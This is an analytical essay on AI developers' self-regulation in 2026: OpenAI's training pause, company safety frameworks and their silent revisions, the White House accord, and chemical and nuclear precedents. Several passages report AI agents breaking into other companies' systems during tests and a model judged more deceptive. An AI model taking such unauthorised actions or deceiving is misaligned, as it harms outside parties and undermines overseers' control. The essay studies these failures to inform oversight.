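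The rules are a weaker explanation for the two-week training pause, because it began before OpenAI had the Astra results that triggered the rules. Pachocki said that some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required. If OpenAI had to go beyond its rules after an accident, the rules were not adequate to prevent that accident.

The accident better explains that pause. Altman told journalists that no single event had been decisive, and that researchers had seen various signs of misalignment while capabilities grew faster than they expected. He may be right that these observations mattered, but OpenAI began restricting research immediately after the break-in. It already had suitable monitoring tools and hadn't used them on the test that went wrong. OpenAI seems to have learned from a mistake that harmed another company.

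OpenAI also could not easily hide this mistake, because the victim was another company. The July break-in is a real example of the "visible disaster" in the earlier arithmetic, where a company with either motive would stop. Knowing how OpenAI responded to accidents that affected nobody else would be more informative.

Others suspected that OpenAI's announcement of a training pause was marketing. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (Shi, 2026) calls it the latest fashionable way for American AI companies to show off what their models can do. Critics had said much the same about GPT-2. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) points out that in September, when Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

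The shortage doesn't explain the August pause, because heavy use of Astra caused the shortage only after the September launch. The shortage might later have made it easier to talk about slowing down. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had broken into another company without it noticing for a week, and that a new model was more deceptive than the last one. A company selling agents to businesses has little to gain from admitting either.

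Politics may have mattered more. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer. Not all restraint that year was therefore purely voluntary. By August the administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In its later policy proposals, OpenAI said it would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

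A record of restraint is useful to a company that wants to help write rules for its industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits for the industry. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The Rupture Brief dates this pause to September, but OpenAI's posts place the two-week pause in the weeks after the July break-in. The September date is either a mistake or refers to another pause, around the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

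Political and commercial motives explain why OpenAI announced its restraint better than they explain why it exercised any. It could have kept training while promising to be careful, and few outsiders would have known. The caution also did not clearly help it against its main rival, Anthropic, which responded to the August announcement by saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, and did not join in. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for at least ten more days, a real but brief example of a company continuing to hold back after a competitor refused to slow down.

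The accident probably caused the two-week pause, and the safety rules probably caused the restrictions on Astra and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra. The accident may also have influenced the later decisions, because OpenAI had tightened its tests in response. If so, GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed under the standards used in June.

### The incidents that review did not prevent

Models from companies other than OpenAI also broke into real systems in 2026. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July, and a fourth by September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta disclosed in August that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system after a mistake by an independent testing company. *The Indian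 Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to Liu, the UK AI Security Institute also found that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation.

All of these companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and many of the incidents happened during tests for the abilities those frameworks cover. The reviewers seem to have been better prepared to judge whether a model was safe to release than whether a test was safe to run. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers may weaken its safeguards and encourage it to attack something, and a fault in the test environment can then expose real systems. Reviewers could understandably overlook this risk, because a safety test looks like a precaution.

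OpenAI says its earlier monitoring focused on models used by its own staff and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Reviewers with limited time have to rank risks, and the accident came from work they had ranked too low.

OpenAI says, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its safeguards for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, its review had produced working protections, but the company had not applied them in its own laboratory. A company worried mainly about its reputation might well protect its product first, because customers and journalists see it, but so could a company worried mainly about safety, if it believed the greatest danger was millions of strangers using the model.

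The incidents show that four well-funded developers, each with specialists and written rules, had a similar gap in their precautions at about the same time. A company comparing itself with its competitors would have seen nothing unusual in its own procedures. The disclosed cases may be incomplete, since OpenAI took a week to notice a break-in at another company and may have missed less obvious ones. The incidents don't show that internal review is useless, because nobody outside these companies knows how many dangerous tests their reviewers redesigned or cancelled, or how many ran without trouble.

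### Decisions that stay secret

Public pauses are a small and unrepresentative sample of reviewers' decisions. Suppose that in one year a company's reviewers have serious doubts about 40 training runs and models, and the company announces that it has stopped two of them. If it quietly went ahead with the other 38, the reviewers stopped only 5% of the work that worried them, and the announcements make review look much more powerful than it is. But if the company also quietly stopped another 18, the reviewers stopped half, and anyone who counted only the announcements would miss nine-tenths of the work they stopped.

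A company has a reason to keep quiet when it releases a model over its reviewers' objections, so customers see an ordinary launch. Astra was partly an exception, because OpenAI published the model's Critical rating and described some of the remaining risks. But OpenAI did not disclose in those documents whether any reviewer had wanted to wait longer.

Decisions to stop training or hold back a model can also stay secret, particularly when they are small or come early. OpenAI would have struggled to drop GPT-6.1 Astra unnoticed because its launch was only weeks away, but a company can drop an experimental model that no customer is waiting for without outsiders noticing. On September 1, OpenAI wrote only one sentence about the smaller runs it was still holding back, without giving their number or explaining what was wrong with them. It may have had good reasons to leave out these details, since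 a list of abandoned experiments would show competitors what it was working on and could help someone repeat a dangerous one.

The two kinds of secrecy bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies knows which is more common. The outside assessors who began working on OpenAI's premises in November might be able to find out, if the company lets them see decisions about training as well as finished models. They would need to publish only how often reviewers objected, how often the work stopped, and how long each stoppage lasted, not the details of any experiment.

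## Whether firms keep their voluntary safety commitments

A public promise gives outsiders something to check even when a company keeps its internal decisions secret. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangers, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting the models' weights, the internal values a thief would need to copy a model. The commitments carried no penalties, and the government set up no system to monitor them.

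In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the commitments' original wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83%), and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%.

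| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Testing by people who try to make a model misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
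| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting weights. (One of the study's tables gives Palantir full marks, though the text gives it none. Counting those marks would raise the average to 23%.)

### What the White House scores measure

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves and left out leaks and press reports. A company with excellent security would score zero if it never discussed it, and a company could score highly by describing its rules well even if its staff ignored them. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. Companies have the best reason to stay silent about security, where details could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure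 must be possible.

Some of the high scores are too generous. Half the companies got credit for watermarking although they made no models that produce sound or pictures. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual exploitation there. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but a company that wants customers would do this without being asked.

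The indicator closest to internal review was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To get the point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did, and the 14 companies that didn't included OpenAI, which had the highest total score.

The study also doesn't compare what companies did with what they would have done without the commitments. A company that was already testing its models in 2022 would get full credit for a promise that changed nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that readers can tell what the companies would have done anyway.

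The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. But the six would probably have scored well without it. Four of them founded it in the same month that they signed the commitments, and all six are large developers with plenty of staff to write safety documents. Membership also raised the scores directly, because Wang and colleagues awarded one of the 30 points largely for belonging, but this accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the gap. Comparing Amazon's and Meta's scores before and after they joined in May 2024 would give better evidence of the Forum's effect.

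### Grading the safety frameworks

The 2024 Seoul commitments included an easily checked promise to publish a frontier safety framework. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed, eight had not published one by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The 12 frameworks that did appear vary a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

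The frameworks were particularly weak on assigning authority. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it was unclear who had the final say.

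This vagueness makes it hard to say whether companies keep their promises. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate" and then doesn't pause, it can say that a pause wasn't appropriate. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may be more useful for helping a company develop its own methods than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They scored documents, not practice, and accept that a company may do better or worse than its documents suggest.

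The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' practices as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator.

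| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Only Meta's overall grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. Some of the decline may be because the index added indicators on military work and serious incidents. No company scored above D+ on preparing for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

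The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it is not a neutral observer. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that sincerely disagrees could lose marks. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. But these are two of ten indicators in one of the six areas, so they can't explain most of the difference between Anthropic and xAI.

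The index also overlaps with the study by Stelling and colleagues, because it takes its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where they did their work. So it isn't surprising that both rank Anthropic first. Comparing them also shows how much a grade depends on the standard, since the same company can get a B- from one and 34% from the other.

The reviewers did identify one real danger. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the index recommended that the company examine the risks of internal use before such use begins. The reviewers had the evidence for this criticism by early June, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

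### The promise to pause

In Seoul the companies also promised, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The companies set their own thresholds and can change them.

The best-known commitment was Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone could hand the lead to less careful developers. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy has strengths, including outside review of the company's risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged it the most detailed framework in the industry. But they found that it had replaced the commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing that depends partly on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute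 wants Anthropic to reverse it.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what people thought it had promised. The company changed its policy openly and gave reasons, and it had always been free to do so. But a pause commitment is only useful if it holds when pausing would set the company back. This one lasted almost two and a half years and never stopped a frontier model. It ended when, by Karnofsky's account, the next thresholds were coming within reach. Any researchers who joined Anthropic because of the promise, or legislators who saw less need for a law because of it, would have good reason to feel misled.

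If Karnofsky is right that the old promise pressured staff to underestimate their models, the new policy could lead to more honest assessments even though it promises less. An outsider could test this by checking whether Anthropic now reports dangers it would previously have had reason to play down.

Other companies made their promises depend on their competitors. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and still keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and Meta has retreated from its own.

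Each of these clauses can look reasonable alone. If a dangerous ability is already available from a careless company, withholding it may protect nobody. But if every company has such a clause, one careless developer allows all the others to relax their safeguards. Suppose company A allows itself to keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of B, its weakest competitor. If B later drops its safeguards, A relaxes its own, and C, which had been watching A, does the same, without any of them breaking its own rules. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

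By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a pause in some form. According to the index, these offers would take effect only if several developers in several countries stopped together on terms that each could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. OpenAI then interrupted some of its training that summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, although its framework didn't require it to. So a company that has made only weak promises may still stop in an emergency.

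### Changes that companies don't announce

Anthropic attracted criticism partly because everyone could see what it had changed in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since version 2.2, it has published a copy of every revision with the additions and deletions marked, which no other developer does.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much AI developers leave out when they describe revisions to their safety frameworks. He collected every version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks and followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions at companies that had published more than one version. For each change that affected what a company had to do, he checked whether the company's own account of the revision would inform a reader of it. For 64% of these changes, the account didn't make clear what had changed and in which direction. About half of those unclear changes weren't mentioned even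 in general terms.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakened or removed commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

If companies left changes out only because the people writing the announcements were busy or unaware of them, they should have missed improvements about as often as retreats. They omitted retreats more often, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict, since an organisation that wants to look responsible has less reason to advertise its retreats. In a more innocent version of this explanation, staff remember to mention a new safeguard they spent months on, but are less likely to mention a deleted sentence because they aren't proud of it.

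A language model did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked about a third of the results individually, but no one else coded them independently. His rules also count a commitment as weakened even if a company strengthened it in another respect, which makes the direction of change look worse. And his count covers only what happened to old commitments, so it leaves out any new ones. The main finding is still hard to dismiss, because companies didn't explain some of their revisions. xAI, for example, published five versions of its framework without explaining any of the four revisions. Across the industry, companies replaced nine files with altered text but kept the same web address or version number, so two readers could have different documents with the same name.

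### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google failed to keep a much simpler promise in 2025. In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on March 25. It published the model card about three weeks later, and the first version was only six pages long.

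Google said this was because the model was still experimental. But members of the public were already using it, so that reason was weaker than if only a few testers had had access. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

Nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone, and it may have resulted more from poor planning than from a decision to hide something. The case is interesting because Google could easily have kept its promise. It had already run tests and needed only to write them up before the launch. A company can also call a release experimental and so decide for itself when its promise begins to apply. Just before the delay, Google had scored 86% for public reporting in the study of the White House commitments. The study's indicators recorded whether a company had published a report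 but did not check whether it came out in time to be useful.

### The White House accord of 2026

The next set of promises came after the summer's hacking incidents. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", have an outside auditor test them, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports.

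Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The agreement also gave no dates. In December, the companies agreed to some dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

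| Deadline | What each company said it would do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

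The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments because in January anyone can ask Meta whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the companies could meet all five deadlines without making a model safer. None of the deadlines is for finishing the audits or publishing the findings. The companies also haven't settled which "key areas" the new controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

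Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business, and open to public checking. The accord does somewhat better on precision but not on the other two. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same five tasks as OpenAI, and an auditor that a company chooses and pays may not be very independent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised a similar concern about outside testers paid by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

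Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's measures. For example, OpenAI already had a safety committee on its board, and Anthropic's policy already provided for outside reviews. A company could therefore keep much of the accord by continuing as it was.

A lack of internal teams also may not have been the main problem. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company had ignored them. If the report is right, some staff saw the danger but lacked the power to make executives act. A new team would help only if it had more authority than those staff did.

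Reactions to the accord were divided. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of hacking incidents were likely to grow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as only a start. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time, but on the day he signed it Trump said the government would not support guardrails on AI. Executives who hoped to avoid a strict federal law therefore had little reason to fear that signing would lead to one. Executives could equally have signed because it was the only national agreement on offer.

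In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House's pre-release checks on frontier models would also be voluntary, and that it would not publish the rules for them. Without the rules, outsiders can't judge whether a company has passed. The task force has been firmer about incidents. When it began work in October, it told developers to report them, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

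### What the law now requires

California and the European Union have made some of these promises compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers the use of models inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

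The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it is complying by following the Act's code of practice, which requires it to keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

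California's fine is tiny by comparison. By mid-2026, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every eleven minutes. Publicity from a state lawsuit would probably worry a developer more than the fine would, so the law still relies partly on companies' concern for their reputation. Private plaintiffs may also use the law. Duball reports that a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in cites the California act.

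Companies still decide what to promise. A developer in California can delete a pause commitment as long as it publishes the new framework and explains the change. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. SB 53 may not have encouraged Anthropic's February revision, although the revision came less than two months after the law took effect. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change a year earlier, before California passed the law.

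Zhu identifies another gap in the law, which requires a company to justify changes to its framework but not to list them all. A company could honestly explain its new approach to testing without mentioning that it had dropped a promise to consult outside experts.

### Volunteering or law

AI firms first published safety frameworks voluntarily, and without those early frameworks California would have had much less to require. But the law explains some of the recent improvements better than voluntary commitment does. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. xAI is the clearest example, because reviewers found little evidence that it had a serious safety team, and such a company is unlikely to have expanded its framework out of conviction alone.

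The law can't explain everything, since four of the nine companies in the index had no published framework in 2026. Three are Chinese and may have little to do with California. The fourth, Mistral, is based in France and ranked last in the index, and it had promised in Seoul to publish a framework. The European code requires a company to give its framework to the AI Office but not to publish it, so Mistral could be meeting its legal duty while breaking its voluntary promise.

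Government testing of models has spread without a law requiring it. At the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US government examine their models for risks. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had them too, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This is an improvement on what Wang and colleagues found. But the new agreements were announced a day after reports that the administration was considering compulsory approval for new models, so the companies may have volunteered for something they expected the government to require.

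A company can also respond differently to a law than to its own promises. Anthropic now has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The compliance framework's wording on updates closely follows the California act, and Anthropic would find it harder to abandon than the voluntary policy. However, its changes are harder for outsiders to check. Zhu found that the framework had gone through four versions by July 2026. It lists the changes between them, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody could check the list. Readers can compare the full text of the old and new versions of the voluntary policy.

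## What voluntary self-regulation did in other industries

AI developers have made joint safety promises only since 2023, and few studies have measured their effects. American chemical and nuclear companies began policing themselves decades earlier. Chemical companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they joined a voluntary programme, so researchers could check whether those that joined became cleaner than those that didn't.

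### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living near a plant appeared to distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. The association said it wanted to improve the public's opinion of its members by improving their environmental and safety performance.

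Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures a company must have but let it choose its own targets. A company required to keep reducing waste could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled one for failing to follow the codes.

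King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the federal inventory of toxic releases. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The rest formed the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant's emissions against what they would expect for its size and line of business, and measured how the scores changed each year.

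Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year, which is small compared with the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes (about 0.4) but unlikely to be due to chance. The contrast was clearer in raw emissions. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before the programme began, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster.

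The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Without a comparison group, the trade association could have cited that fall as proof that Responsible Care worked.

King and Lenox suggest that membership gave companies a "smoke screen". Dirty and clean companies could both point to the same programme, so campaigners and customers had less reason to press the dirty ones. Campaigners may also have focused on the companies that hadn't joined, which would explain why those improved faster. King and Lenox point out that the companies were prompted to act by the public's opinion of the industry, not by pollution itself. A trade association can repair its members' reputation without reducing their pollution.

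### How researchers deal with selection effects

Companies chose whether to join, and those that did were already larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than those that didn't. They also polluted more than others in the same line of business. Their slower progress could therefore be a selection effect, since companies that joined because they found it hard to clean up would have improved slowly anyway. If companies had instead joined when they were already planning to clean up, the programme would have looked more effective than it was.

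The simplest remedy is to adjust for differences that researchers can measure. King and Lenox adjusted for a company's size, its starting emissions, how polluting its line of business was and how well known it was, which they measured by asking MBA students which names they recognised. But this can't account for unmeasured differences, such as how much a chief executive cares about the environment.

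A fixed-effects comparison compares each company with itself before and after it joins, which removes the effect of permanent differences between companies. When King and Lenox did this, members' relative scores still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Most members had joined at the start and stayed, so the result depended on the few that joined or left later. Members' improvement also sped up less after 1990, and that difference remained significant. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to speed up its members' progress than that it had slowed that progress.

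Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies, from 1988 to 2001. They handled selection with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect the pollution being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, meeting the programme's standards will cost Dow less, so it becomes more likely to join. But pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits, so researchers can use the Louisiana plant to study the effect of membership.

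As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of companies that face pressure at their other plants join, compared with 20% of companies that don't. Suppose also that plants under no pressure themselves emit an average of 104 units in the first group and 100 in the second. Pressure elsewhere then raises membership by 40 percentage points and average emissions by 4 units. If it affects these plants only through membership, the 40 additional members per 100 companies account for the whole 4-unit difference, so membership raises emissions at their plants by an average of 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 units.

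This method doesn't work for a company with only one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two other instruments: whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how many other companies in its line of business had joined.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that plants owned by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution from all plants in the sample fell by about 4% a year on average, so the increase associated with membership was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

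The estimate depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, pollution there would rise even if membership had no effect. The size of the estimate also seems sensitive to the data and method. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, found an effect between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. Both research teams relied on emissions that companies reported themselves, and members may have reported more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. It is fairly well established that the programme failed to reduce its members' pollution, but less certain that it made them 15.9% dirtier.

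The programme may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as their instrument, expecting it to affect whether a company joined but not how many accidents it had. That assumption is also open to question, since a company that replaces leaky equipment to satisfy a pollution inspector may prevent an explosion too.

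If both results are right, the same voluntary programme reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion that kills a worker makes the news, and the public learns whose plant it was. Emissions figures were also public, but identifying the companies that were doing badly meant adjusting the figures for toxicity, company size and line of business, as King and Lenox did. A company concerned about its reputation would therefore have had more reason to prevent accidents than to cut emissions.

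The industry eventually changed the scheme. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member needed independent third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that says his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. If so, outside researchers with good data helped bring about improvements that ten years of self-assessment had not produced.

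### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the executives' belief that a disaster at one company's plant would threaten every other company's business.

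Staff from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected each plant with experienced people from other companies and gave the results to the chief executive personally. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives also attended a closed annual session where they saw all the plants ranked from best to worst. A plant's rating affected what its owner paid for insurance. If a company didn't respond, INPO could take the matter to the company's board.

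According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that made the institute stronger. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down a plant, or delay starting one, until they had resolved a safety problem. This cost the companies money, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off, but the account comes from an industry outlet.

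The US General Accounting Office noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that INPO had no legal authority over the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did have that authority, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The commission was also considering stricter rules in the early 1980s, and INPO may partly have been an attempt to forestall them by showing that the industry could manage by itself.

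People disagree about how much the regulator mattered. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and tough but private peer review, rather than to federal authority. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a commission official who complained in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". A weak regulator would make it harder to explain INPO's success by fear of the law. But companies might still have feared being reported by INPO, even if the commission rarely acted alone.

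The evidence that INPO caused the improvement is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every American company that ran a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Plants might have become safer anyway, because operators gained experience or because the Three Mile Island accident had frightened them. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger identify the same difficulty in other industries with only a few large companies, where almost every company joins a programme at once. INPO also kept its reports confidential, which may have made inspectors more candid but left outsiders with less to check.

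### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The nuclear case suggests that a strong regulator helps self-regulation, but a single industry can't show what happens when regulators behave differently. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) compared many industrial facilities that came under the US Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of those that promised to regulate themselves went on to comply better with the law.

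Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. The two findings are compatible. A manager who promises reform to end a dispute with an inspector may lose interest once the dispute is over, while one who volunteers presumably has another reason to care. Close inspection then discourages backsliding and gives the manager some assurance that competitors aren't cheating.

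Selection could explain part of this result too, because regulators probably threaten the worst offenders, who might have broken their promises anyway. Short and Toffel did find that facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. If that is also true of AI, voluntary promises will have the least effect on the developers that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

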